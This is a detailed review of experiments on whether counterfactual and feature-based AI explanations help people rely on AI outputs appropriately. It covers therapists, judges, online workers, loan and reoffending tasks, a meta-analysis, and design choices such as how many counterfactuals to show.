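In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) recruited seven therapists, with nearly 13 years of experience on average, and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. For each video, they judged how fully the patient completed the movement or whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning. They recorded a first assessment, then saw the AI's output with an explanation and gave a final assessment. An expert therapist's earlier assessments served as the correct answers.

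Each participant made eight decisions under each of two conditions. In one, they saw a chart of the three features that mattered most to the output. In the other, they saw the same chart plus a text listing changes that would have flipped the output, which the researchers generated with DiCE. The experiment therefore tested adding counterfactuals to a feature-based explanation, not replacing that explanation with counterfactuals.

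Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure is 29 of 136 decisions, and it is really the net gain in correct decisions across all cases, in percentage points. It isn't a relative reduction in overreliance. Because each person saw five wrong outputs and three right ones per condition, the paper's counts also give the change for each kind of output:

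| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong outputs followed | 11 of 35 (31 points) | 28 of 50 (56 points) | 39 of 85 (46 points) |
| Fewer right outputs followed | 6 of 21 (29 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) | 10 of 51 (20 points) |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 5 of 56 (9 points) | 24 of 80 (30 points) | 29 of 136 (21 points) |

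The therapists became less likely to follow the system's outputs, by about the same amount whether the outputs were right or wrong. Their net gain came almost entirely from the unusual mix of cases, and they would have done worse with a system that was usually right. The laypeople became much more selective about which outputs they followed, at least by these counts.

However, the counts don't fit well with the paper's other measure of performance, the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms (here with 100 as perfect). On the wrong outputs, seeing the AI lowered everyone's score compared with working alone:

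| Fall in F1 on wrong outputs, compared with working alone | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Features and counterfactuals | 2.8 | 14.0 |

By this measure, the AI harmed the laypeople's performance by only 4 points less when counterfactuals were added, whereas by the counts they did 56 percentage points better. F1 isn't the same as the share of correct decisions, but it would be surprising if the two differed this much. One possible reason is that people's first assessments were already much better in the counterfactual condition, perhaps because its videos were easier. If so, most of the 21 points did not come from the explanations. The F1 scores are the safer guide because they account for how well people did before they saw the AI. They suggest that counterfactuals helped a little, but also show that people judged these cases better without the AI.

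Participants rated the system with counterfactuals as less useful, more frustrating and more effortful than the version with features only, and took 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. But when asked which version they preferred, they split evenly. Average trust was about 74 out of 100 with features only and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure better calibrated because the system was right on only 37.5% of the cases, but they had picked those cases to include many errors. On patients it had not trained on, the model had F1 scores of 93 out of 100 for range of movement and 79 for compensation, so the higher level of trust might be more appropriate in ordinary use.

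### Predicting whether defendants will reoffend

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, ran a much larger experiment. They analysed answers from 559 online workers, who each saw 30 real defendants and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each was to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's profile, and another also saw a model's risk score. Four more groups saw the score with an explanation:

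- Diverse counterfactuals: three DiCE examples that could change any of the model's six features.
- Selective counterfactuals: three DiCE examples that could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.
- Complete feature-based: every feature that raised or lowered the score, in order of importance.
- Selective feature-based: only the strongest feature in each direction.

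The researchers turned each rating into a probability and scored it as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect score is 1. The gain in the table is the fraction of the gap between unaided people's score and the model's score that each group closed.

| What people saw with the profile | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
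| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |
| Complete feature-based | 0.76 | 54% |
| Selective feature-based | 0.75 | 47% |

The model alone scored 0.80. Every group that saw an explanation did better than the unaided group, but none did significantly better than the people who saw a risk score without an explanation.

Ibrahim and colleagues then looked only at the defendants the model had misjudged, those it scored as high-risk who did not reoffend or as low-risk who did. On these cases, people shown diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than people shown the score without an explanation (p < .05). None of the other explanations had this effect. The paper doesn't give the size of the improvement or mention adjusting for the four comparisons. Even if no explanation had any effect, four independent tests would have roughly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one significant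 result.

People could also improve on the model's mistakes without recognising them. Someone who always answers 6 when the model gives a risk score of 8 would have a squared error of 0.36 instead of 0.64 if the defendant does not reoffend, and 0.16 instead of 0.04 if the defendant does. They would do better than the model on its mistakes and worse on its correct predictions, without knowing which is which. Something similar may have happened here, because the diverse counterfactual group did better on the mistakes but had a slightly lower average overall. The counterfactuals always showed the opposite outcome, which could have moved people's answers towards the middle of the scale.

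There is some evidence that diverse counterfactuals help people judge a model's accuracy. Only the group shown them gave accuracy ratings that matched how accurate the model had been on the defendants they saw. But only the group given complete feature-based explanations could tell how fair the model had been. Every group, including the one without explanations, let the model influence them more when it was more accurate, and no group's confidence matched its performance.

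None of the explanations narrowed the gap between participants' false alarm rates for Black and white defendants, compared with the unexplained score. Participants in all groups lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones, and the difference was largest with diverse counterfactuals (0.59 points, against 0.15 with the unexplained score). One participant said they did this deliberately, to correct for racism in the algorithm. No explanation improved all three of accuracy, reliability and fairness.

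The participants had more specific complaints about the DiCE counterfactuals than about the feature-based explanations. One objected that the counterfactuals described what would have changed the algorithm's score "but not why it decided the way it did". Another started ignoring them because the changes were too extreme, with "really high numbers of other convictions or weird crimes". The researchers had asked DiCE for random, varied examples, so the extreme changes may be a fault of the settings and not of counterfactuals in general.

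Other participants did use the counterfactuals to question the score. One lowered the rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. Another thought the algorithm was "off base" because it would have given a lower score to a defendant with more juvenile misdemeanours. The participant had no way to tell whether this was a real flaw in the model or a leftover change that had nothing to do with the lower score, like the reduced income in Mothilal and colleagues' loan example.

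### Do counterfactuals always make people more sceptical?

Some experiments found that counterfactual explanations made people rely on the AI more. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), this increase was significant for interval counterfactuals, which give ranges instead of exact values, compared with no explanation. Counterfactuals with exact values had a similar but non-significant effect. The increase for intervals disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case.

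The results may disagree partly because the comparison groups differ. If feature-based explanations make people agree with a system much more often and counterfactuals do so only slightly, counterfactuals will seem to reduce overreliance when compared with feature-based explanations and increase it when compared with no explanation. This could reconcile the interval result with that of Lee and Chew, who compared counterfactuals with feature-based explanations. It doesn't explain the result of Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared counterfactuals with a score given without an explanation.

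### What a meta-analysis found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 reports. On average, people given AI support with explanations were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people given no support, but only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people given AI support without explanations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 0.09 would be a gain of about 1.4 points.

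Even that estimate may be too high, because weaker studies reported larger benefits. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

Haag also estimated the effect for each type of explanation:

| Explanation | Effect compared with AI support alone | 95% interval |
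|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between types were not significant. With the same 15-point standard deviation, the interval for counterfactuals runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 3. The typical gain of nearly 10 points that Cau and Spano's coefficient would imply looks unlikely.

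But this estimate covers more than counterfactuals, because Haag put rule-based explanations in the same category. Of the six reports that compared this category with AI support alone, two tested rules. A third, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested predicted outcomes of lending decisions. According to Haag, people in that experiment tended to rely on the AI when they saw predicted outcomes, especially when the AI was wrong.

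The analysis leaves out all four experiments in which counterfactuals seemed to help, the two on loans and the two above. Lee and Chew's wouldn't have qualified, because Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support. Haag also measured only overall accuracy, so an explanation that helped reviewers when the system was wrong but hindered them equally when it was right would appear to have no effect.

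### When is it worth checking an explanation?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice. A person can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem alone or check the explanation. Accepting takes almost no effort, so an explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone and being right matters enough to the person.

Five studies with 731 people tested whether an explanation helps people reject an AI's wrong suggestions. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the path as without it. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, they accepted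 fewer wrong suggestions with the path. The path helped less when it was given as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn a larger bonus.

Counterfactuals for a loan have little in common with the highlighted path. Reading three altered applications probably takes as long as reading the original, which the reviewer still has to judge afterwards. In Lee and Chew's experiment, counterfactuals added 18 seconds to each decision, so if they reduced overreliance, it wasn't by making checking quicker.

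Counterfactual explanations may instead have worked by slowing people down. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study by Buçinca and others that forced people to think before they accepted an answer, for example by making them wait. This reduced agreement with wrong outputs but also with right ones, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Lee and Chew had hoped that counterfactuals would work this way, and the results from their therapists look similar. If this is the main benefit, a bank could get it more easily by adding a short delay.

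### How much can a counterfactual verify?

Fok and Weld think that ease of checking matters only if the explanation lets people check whether the answer is correct. They list 29 combinations of study and task. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, as the maze path does, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation mostly described how the AI had reached its answer. In 21 of those, the person and the AI together did not beat the better of the two alone. In the remaining three they did, but showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation also worked.

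The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, anyone can recognise a correct answer to a maze or trivia question, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. None of the 29 entries lists counterfactuals as the explanation, so applying the theory to counterfactuals is an extrapolation.

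A reviewer can verify a counterfactual, for example by entering a loan of £12,000 and seeing whether the system approves it. But she can't learn from this whether the applicant would repay the £18,000 requested. At most, an unreasonable change in the counterfactual is a clue that the system's output may be wrong.

Fok and Weld give two reasons why clues of this kind often fail. The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a reviewer who notices the problem rejects a correct answer. In this invented example, the system is wrong on 20 of 100 applications, and the counterfactual looks odd for 40% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones:

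| Counterfactual | System right | System wrong | Share of outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks odd | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Looks sensible | 72 | 12 | 14% |

In this example, the system is wrong on 50% of applications with odd counterfactuals, compared with 20% of all applications. But a reviewer who overrules every output with an odd counterfactual corrects eight mistakes and makes eight new ones, so her accuracy is the same as if she had accepted every output. If the system were wrong on only 10 applications, she would correct four mistakes and make nine new ones. Odd counterfactuals improve her accuracy only if she has time to investigate those applications and does so, for example by asking for a payslip. She would still miss the 12 mistakes with sensible counterfactuals.

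No explanation can remove uncertainty about the future. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical applications, one of whom repays while the other defaults. If the AI recommends both loans and a reviewer accepts both, then by the usual definition she has relied on it appropriately once and overrelied once, although she couldn't have told the borrowers apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge her by whether she follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would. By that standard, some of the overreliance in experiments on loans and reoffending isn't a mistake.

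An explanation can also give reasons against the answer itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested these counter-explanations, showing them only when a person's trust in the AI was at least 8 out of 10. They reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in almost all the settings tested. For the rejected loan, a counter-explanation might be that the applicant has repaid a larger loan before, which is a reason to think he would repay this one.

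## Which reviewers and which tasks benefit most?

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers with little experience of the decisions they were making. People who make such decisions for a living may use counterfactuals differently. In Lee and Chew's study, for example, the therapists grew warier of both right and wrong outputs, while the laypeople seemed to become more selective. However, the study included only seven therapists.

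### Judges and imaginary defendants

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed counterfactuals to eight sitting US state court judges with an average of 16.4 years on the bench. All eight worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used to advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses nine facts, such as the defendant's age and earlier failures to appear in court, to score the risk of a new arrest and the risk of a missed hearing, each from 1 to 6. A local table converts the scores into a recommendation, ranging from simple release to detention.

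The researchers invented realistic defendants based on case records from an Iowa county. Each judge thought aloud while working through the cases in a video call of about an hour. For each case, the judge made a decision with the tool's recommendation on the screen, then saw the counterfactuals and could change the decision. Each counterfactual was a single change to the defendant's record that would have altered the recommendation. The screen listed changes toward a more lenient recommendation and changes toward a stricter one in separate boxes. The judges completed about 35 cases in total, an average of 4.4 each.

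At first, all eight judges mistook the counterfactuals for new facts about the defendant. One read that the defendant had one failure to appear instead of two, and asked if that was now the record. Others couldn't see how a record could have become both better and worse. When a counterfactual added a hypothetical pending charge, one judge asked what the charge was.

After the interviewers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the counterfactuals and kept their original decisions. One judge asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?", which became the paper's title. Yacoby and colleagues had hoped the judges would treat the counterfactuals as information about the tool, and perhaps trust a recommendation less if a small change would have reversed it.

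Poor instructions could have explained this, so the researchers gave the last four judges an interactive presentation on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. These judges could explain the idea back, but they still misread the counterfactuals in actual cases and then ignored them, as the first four had.

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would still have happened if the defendant had acted differently. The counterfactuals instead changed the defendant's past record, and a judge sees a defendant with a different record as a different person. Laypeople may find such changes easier to accept, since one participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment used a counterfactual about age to lower a defendant's risk rating.

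The judges may have had other reasons for not using the counterfactuals. They had announced a decision before seeing them, and may not have wanted to take it back. Some gave the tool little weight anyway. One never looked at its recommendations in court and thought it invalid for domestic violence cases, so learning how sensitive it was would hardly have mattered. Yacoby and colleagues add that a different screen or longer training might have changed the result. The cases had no right answers, so the study can't show whether using the counterfactuals would have improved the judges' decisions.

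The misreading is more serious than the indifference. A judge who mistook an imaginary conviction for a real one, with no interviewer to correct the mistake, could detain someone because of it.

One judge described two ways counterfactuals might help. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would start to question the calculation behind it. The judge could also imagine using counterfactuals in a hearing. Suppose a recommendation depends on an old failure to appear, and the lawyers explain that the defendant has since been through treatment. The counterfactual would show what the tool would recommend without that entry. A reviewer who knows that a missed payment was the bank's error uses a counterfactual in the same way, by combining it with a fact the system doesn't have.

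Loan officers may take to counterfactuals more easily than judges, because a bank can offer a smaller loan but a court can't change a defendant's past. Neither loan experiment set out to recruit loan officers, though, so this is a guess.

### Does it help to know the subject?

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, cite Celar and Byrne (2023) as evidence that counterfactuals improve people's own decisions. Celar and Byrne also tested whether it matters how familiar the subject is. They ran four experiments, each with between 173 and 186 people. In each, some participants used a drink-driving app like the one in Warren and colleagues' study, and the others used an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The two apps had the same numbers and logic but different labels, so a drinker's weight,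 for example, became an exposure limit.

Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's output and either a counterfactual or a causal sentence, and rated how helpful each sentence was. They then saw 16 new cases without any output. In two of the experiments, they predicted the app's output. In the other two, they imagined the case was their own and decided whether to drive, or whether to handle the chemical. The app was always right in the first two experiments. In the last two, the app and its explanations were always wrong.

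| App's outputs | Task | Agreement with the app, familiar subject | Agreement with the app, unfamiliar subject | Counterfactual compared with causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Predict the app | 66% | 56% | No significant difference |
| Right | Own decision | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual higher (p ≈ .03) |
| Wrong | Predict the app | 42% | 52% | No significant difference |
| Wrong | Own decision | 43% | 53% | No significant difference |

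Knowledge helped people whichever explanation they had seen. With a familiar subject, they agreed with the app more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. The app is always wrong in the last row, so 43% agreement means that people made 57% of their decisions correctly.

But the four experiments gave no sign that counterfactuals in particular become more useful when people know the subject. The difference between counterfactual and causal sentences did not depend significantly on familiarity in any of them (p-values from .12 to .99). With only 40 to 49 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

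The only advantage for counterfactuals, found in the second experiment, also depended on the kind of case. People who had seen counterfactuals were about 15 percentage points more accurate when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points less accurate when it was unsafe. Half the cases were of each kind, so the overall gain was only 3 or 4 points, and it would have disappeared if two-thirds of the cases had been unsafe.

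Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. For a driver under the alcohol limit, this is the counterfactual (for example, that he would have been over the limit on an empty stomach), while for a driver over the limit it is the causal explanation. If the same is true of lending, reviewers might learn more from counterfactuals about approved loans, which describe a rejection, than from counterfactuals about rejected loans. The reports of the two loan experiments include no test of this.

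Helpfulness ratings suggest that people with some knowledge of the subject can recognise a bad explanation. When the app was wrong, people who knew the subject rated its explanations as much less helpful. A low rating from a knowledgeable reviewer may therefore sometimes indicate a mistake by the system rather than an unclear explanation. Participants in those experiments rated counterfactuals and causal sentences about equally, although participants in the first experiment had clearly preferred counterfactuals.

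These people made their decisions without seeing the app's output, so the experiments don't measure how a reviewer would rely on it. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) came closer to a reviewer's task. In its experiments, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction alone, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one.

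Some participants saw no explanation. The rest saw counterfactuals, similar cases, feature importance for the model overall, or feature contribution for the current case.

According to Wang and Yin, a good explanation should help people understand the model, notice when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. Upadhyay and colleagues report that Wang and Yin found these effects in the reoffending task, where feature-based explanations helped with all three.

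Wang and Yin's longer article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), reports three experiments covering both simpler and more complex models. When people knew little about the subject, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. When they knew more, feature contribution explanations achieved more of the aims, even with a complex model.

Knowledge seems to make some explanations more useful, but the clearest gain was for a feature-based explanation, which is a reason to doubt that counterfactuals are the natural choice for knowledgeable reviewers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because predicting crime and predicting tree cover differ in many ways besides familiarity. Celar and Byrne avoided that problem by changing only the labels. The comparison between crime and tree cover also relied on participants' own sense of how much they knew, and someone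 can feel well informed about crime without being good at predicting it.

### Does it depend on how much people enjoy thinking?

In the loan experiment, need for cognition made no measurable difference to average accuracy, but it might still affect which explanation suits a person. Cau and Spano's combined analysis of loan and job-screening decisions suggested that it does for local (feature-based) and model-centric explanations (rules and other summaries). The table shows how often people would follow a wrong, low-confidence output in the job-screening task, calculated from their regression coefficients.

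| Need for cognition | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 81% | 62% |
| High | 67% | 80% |

By these figures, the local explanation helped people who don't much enjoy thinking resist wrong outputs, but it misled people who do enjoy it. Cau and Spano suggest that the first group benefits from something concrete, while people in the second think more deeply about the explanation and find reasons why the wrong output makes sense.

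The evidence for this is thin. Only the difference between the two groups was significant. The improvement among people with a low need for cognition was not significant by itself (p = .10), so the analysis doesn't establish that the local explanation helped them. In the original job-screening experiment, where people could choose to open explanations, a high need for cognition did not reduce overreliance.

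The comparison didn't include counterfactuals. Under Cau and Spano's theory, they could either help or hinder thoughtful reviewers. A counterfactual gives such a reviewer more material for talking herself into a wrong answer, but also a specific claim to question, such as whether £6,000 should decide the case.

### Helping an applicant succeed next time

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to help people get a better result in future. Upadhyay and colleagues tested how well counterfactuals do this in three experiments, each with about 100 participants. Participants played career counsellors to students whom a system had rejected for internships. Each student's CV showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses for the student, each worth one extra star, from a three-semester timetable. They had to get the student accepted in as few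 semesters as possible because the student was struggling to pay rent. The system's decisions and explanations did not take the timetable into account.

In the first experiment, every participant handled some cases with a counterfactual and others with reason codes. The counterfactual gave one set of star ratings that the system would have accepted. Reason codes are a list of the main reasons for a refusal, similar to those lenders already use. In this experiment, the list ranked the three skills that mattered most.

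In some cases the student could finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. In others, those courses took three semesters, but a different combination would have worked in two.

| Explanation | Students accepted | Semesters when the timetable suited the counterfactual | Semesters when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |

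Counterfactuals and reason codes led to about the same number of acceptances (p = .57). But when the timetable didn't suit the counterfactual, people who saw it chose much slower plans (p < .0001). Successful plans took either two or three semesters, and theirs averaged 2.90, so only about one in ten used the faster route, compared with about half with reason codes. Most participants who saw the counterfactual simply followed it, while those with reason codes thought more about timing.

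Unlike participants in the two loan experiments, most of these participants (74%) preferred the counterfactual, often because it gave exact numbers. But they did worse with it in the harder cases.

The second experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart of how much each skill counted. The chart gave people more information, but their plans took slightly longer when the timetable was awkward (2.62 semesters against 2.52, p = .01). Some participants saw a long bar for one skill and waited for a course in it.

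The third experiment compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side.

| Explanation | Students accepted | Semesters when both counterfactuals suited the timetable | Semesters when one did | Semesters when neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 |

People got more students accepted when they saw two counterfactuals (p < .0001). If one of the two suited the timetable, they usually picked it, but if neither did, they rarely found the faster route that was still available. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend showing more than one counterfactual when using them for this purpose. Their experiments don't show how much the second one adds, because no participant group saw both one and two counterfactuals under the same timetables.

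They also split each experiment's results by need for cognition. The differences between counterfactuals and reason codes were much the same for both groups. The only exception was in the experiment with the bar chart, where people with a high need for cognition planned faster with reason codes than with the chart, while the others did equally badly with both. This is better evidence about counterfactuals and need for cognition than Cau and Spano's comparison, although the task did not involve reviewing an output.

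### Why this doesn't settle the reviewer's case

The internship system's rule decided who was accepted, so the system was never wrong in the sense that matters to a reviewer, and anyone who copied the counterfactual exactly was certain to succeed. A reviewer has to judge whether the output is right, and the counterfactual doesn't give her an answer to copy.

In these experiments, counterfactuals did harm by steering people towards one route when another would have suited them better. Suppose the rejected loan applicant needs the full £18,000 to buy a van. A counterfactual with a smaller loan is no use to him, but a list of reasons with the missed payment at the top might lead him to wait until that payment is more than a year old, which would raise his score to 0.65 under the bank's formula. The reviewer isn't looking for a route to approval, so this harm doesn't arise for her.

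The success of two counterfactuals shows that people can choose the more convenient of two sets of instructions and follow it, but not that they would notice a mistaken rejection. Upadhyay and colleagues think that their participants relied too much on counterfactuals, whereas Lee and Chew reported that counterfactuals reduced overreliance. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting.

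Reviewers may also be allowed to see more than applicants. Upadhyay and colleagues assumed that an organisation won't show applicants its whole decision rule, because applicants could game it. A bank has less reason to hide the rule from its own staff, so it could give a reviewer many counterfactuals along with the weight of every attribute.

In both tasks, a counterfactual might draw attention away from facts the system doesn't have. People who saw one tended to concentrate on the changes it named and neglect the timetable, which wasn't in the system's data. A reviewer could likewise spend her time on the loan amount and forget to ask about a new job that isn't on the form. Nobody in these experiments had to make that kind of judgement, so this is only a possibility.

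### Which of these conditions have researchers tested directly?

Celar and Byrne compared familiar and unfamiliar topics, changing only the labels. Their results are the best evidence here on whether topic knowledge makes counterfactuals more useful, but they compared counterfactuals only with causal sentences. Lee and Chew compared professionals with laypeople on the same task, though with only 17 people. Upadhyay and colleagues directly compared counterfactuals with reason codes under different timetables, so their finding about awkward timetables is well supported for people planning a new application.

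The other conditions are inferred by comparing studies. The judges had no lay comparison group, so it isn't clear whether their reaction came from their profession, the tool or the screen. The idea that need for cognition changes how reviewers use counterfactuals comes from combining a study of other kinds of explanation with a study of a different task. The claim that counterfactuals suit applicants and reviewers differently is based on reasoning about the two tasks, because none of these researchers gave the same counterfactuals to both groups.

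## Which ways of presenting counterfactuals make them clearer, and do they keep the benefit?

Cau and Spano tested one fixed table of counterfactuals, so its low ratings and possible gain in accuracy may not apply to other designs. Other researchers have varied how many changes people see, whether the changes lead to a better or worse result, and how much control people have over them. Some of these choices affected ratings or learning. But none of the new experiments below asked people to overrule a system that was sometimes wrong, so they can't show whether a clearer design would keep any gain in accuracy.

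### How many changes to show

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, had 280 online participants rate explanations of a credit-risk model in early 2024. Each person saw either a plain list of reasons, a counterfactual, or a counterfactual with an added "even if" clause describing a change that would not alter the output. The explanations mentioned one, two or three attributes.

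Across all three kinds, people were more likely to find an explanation detailed enough when it had more attributes (about 35% with one, 50% with two and 60% with three), but they found explanations with two attributes the most understandable, slightly ahead of those with three. The effect on understandability differed by kind. People found ordinary counterfactuals about equally understandable with one, two or three changes, while plain lists became more understandable as attributes were added and "even if" explanations became less so.

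These results are preliminary, and the percentages conflict because an average can't be higher than all of its parts. More than 80% of the answers about two-attribute explanations were positive, but when the researchers split the results by kind, the best combinations reached only about 75%. The experiment also measured only ratings, so it can't show which amount of detail helps people use an explanation.

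The evidence here favours showing more than one separate counterfactual. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues report in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that, in Bove and colleagues' loan experiment, several counterfactuals improved both tested understanding and ratings compared with a single one. Cutting the loan study's three counterfactuals to one might therefore simplify the screen but reduce people's understanding.

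### One change shared by several cases

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) draws on an idea from dairy farmers testing a system that predicts udder infections. The farmers often saw predictions for several similar cows at once, and thought one shared explanation would tell them more about illness in the herd than a different one for each cow.

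The researchers' algorithm starts with five similar cases that have the same output. It runs DiCE on each and notes which attributes DiCE changes most often. It then takes values for those attributes from real cases with the opposite output, tries them on all five cases, and keeps the values that flip the most outputs. In an example about income, separate counterfactuals have Tom working 50 hours a week, Mary 62 and Joe 45 to be classed as high earners, while the group counterfactual uses 50 hours for all three.

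In the experiment, 207 people studied 40 cases with explanations and then predicted the model's output on 40 new cases without help. Some of those who saw group counterfactuals also got a hint that the person in each case belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

| Explanation | Correct predictions in the test | Improvement since training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counterfactuals | 81.6% | 1.9 points |
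| Group counterfactuals | 83.9% | 4.9 points |
| Group counterfactuals with a hint | 83.2% | 3.4 points |

The type of explanation had no significant overall effect (p = .84). The 2.3-point gap between separate and group counterfactuals is less than one extra correct answer in 40, and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 5.5 points. Warren and colleagues still describe the improvement as "modest but definite" because a test for a steady rise from the first row to the third was significant (p = .013), although the average in the third row is lower than in the second. Participants already got about 80% right during training, which left little room for any explanation to help.

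The researchers also advise designers to show grouped cases one after another, because people did better on sets whose cases happened to appear close together. This advice is based on only eight sets of cases, too few for any of the correlations to reach the usual significance level. People who saw separate counterfactuals showed the same tendency, so seeing similar cases together may help regardless of the type of explanation.

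This experiment measured objective understanding and used only cases the model had classified correctly. Grouping could still help a reviewer spot a recurring fault. If she sees that ten rejected applicants would all have been approved had they applied online, she is more likely to notice the problem than if she sees one such case among many different ones. But a shared value is usually not the smallest change that would get each applicant approved, so she learns less about how close any one of them was to approval.

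### Better results or worse ones

A counterfactual can describe a better result or a worse one. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) compared the two with 161 new players of the alien-feeding game. After every second round, one group saw a choice that would have given a better result, another saw a choice that would have given a worse one, and a third saw one of each. Players in a fourth group saw only their own past choices.

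Players who saw only better choices did best. They were clearly ahead of the group without explanations from the fourth of the 12 rounds, and ahead of the other two groups by the eighth. Players who saw both kinds did better than those without explanations in the last five rounds, but players who saw only worse choices did not. Despite these differences in performance, the four groups' average ratings of the feedback's clarity and usability ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 and did not differ significantly (p = .147).

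The game may exaggerate the advantage, because the pack's size carries over from round to round and an early discovery keeps helping in later rounds. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that seeing better choices helped players because it matched their goal of improving their results.

A reviewer, by contrast, wants to make the right decision, whether that is an approval or a rejection. Her software can't choose the better direction either, because a counterfactual for a yes-or-no output always describes the opposite output. In the loan experiment, five of the eight scored outputs were approvals, including two of the three wrong ones, so people saw counterfactuals about rejection for most of the mistakes they needed to catch. If such counterfactuals were useless to reviewers, most of the apparent gain on wrong outputs would be hard to explain.

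Reviewers may still dislike them. Kuhl and colleagues cite an earlier study of advertising and loan decisions, in which people preferred a ranking of attributes to a counterfactual after a good outcome but had no clear preference after a bad one. Celar and Byrne's results, described in the previous section, suggest that people learn more from explanations that mention the bad outcome. The best direction probably depends on the task, and no experiment here has varied direction for reviewers.

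### Letting people steer the search

Reviewers could test their own suspicions if they could choose which attributes may change. Kölmel and colleagues examined this kind of control in a laboratory study published in 2026. Sixty-four students spent half an hour using DiCE counterfactuals to work out how a model used five unnamed attributes. All could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group had fixed settings, another had settings that the system changed at random, and a third used sliders to make an attribute more or less likely to change or to exclude it.

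| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets of counterfactuals generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they didn't understand the model any better. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out small differences, but the sliders are unlikely to have improved understanding by more than about 0.6 points out of 10. People with sliders also found the work more demanding and frustrating, though satisfaction was similar in all three groups.

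Students with fixed settings felt they understood the algorithm best, although their test scores were no higher. Self-rated understanding is therefore the wrong reason for a designer to choose the fixed version over the other two. The better reason is that students needed less effort to get the same result.

The students couldn't use outside knowledge, because the attributes were called A to E. A loan officer who suspects that applying by phone counts against people would have a reason to move the slider for that attribute. Kölmel and colleagues recommend guided controls, such as ones that explain what an adjustment would test.

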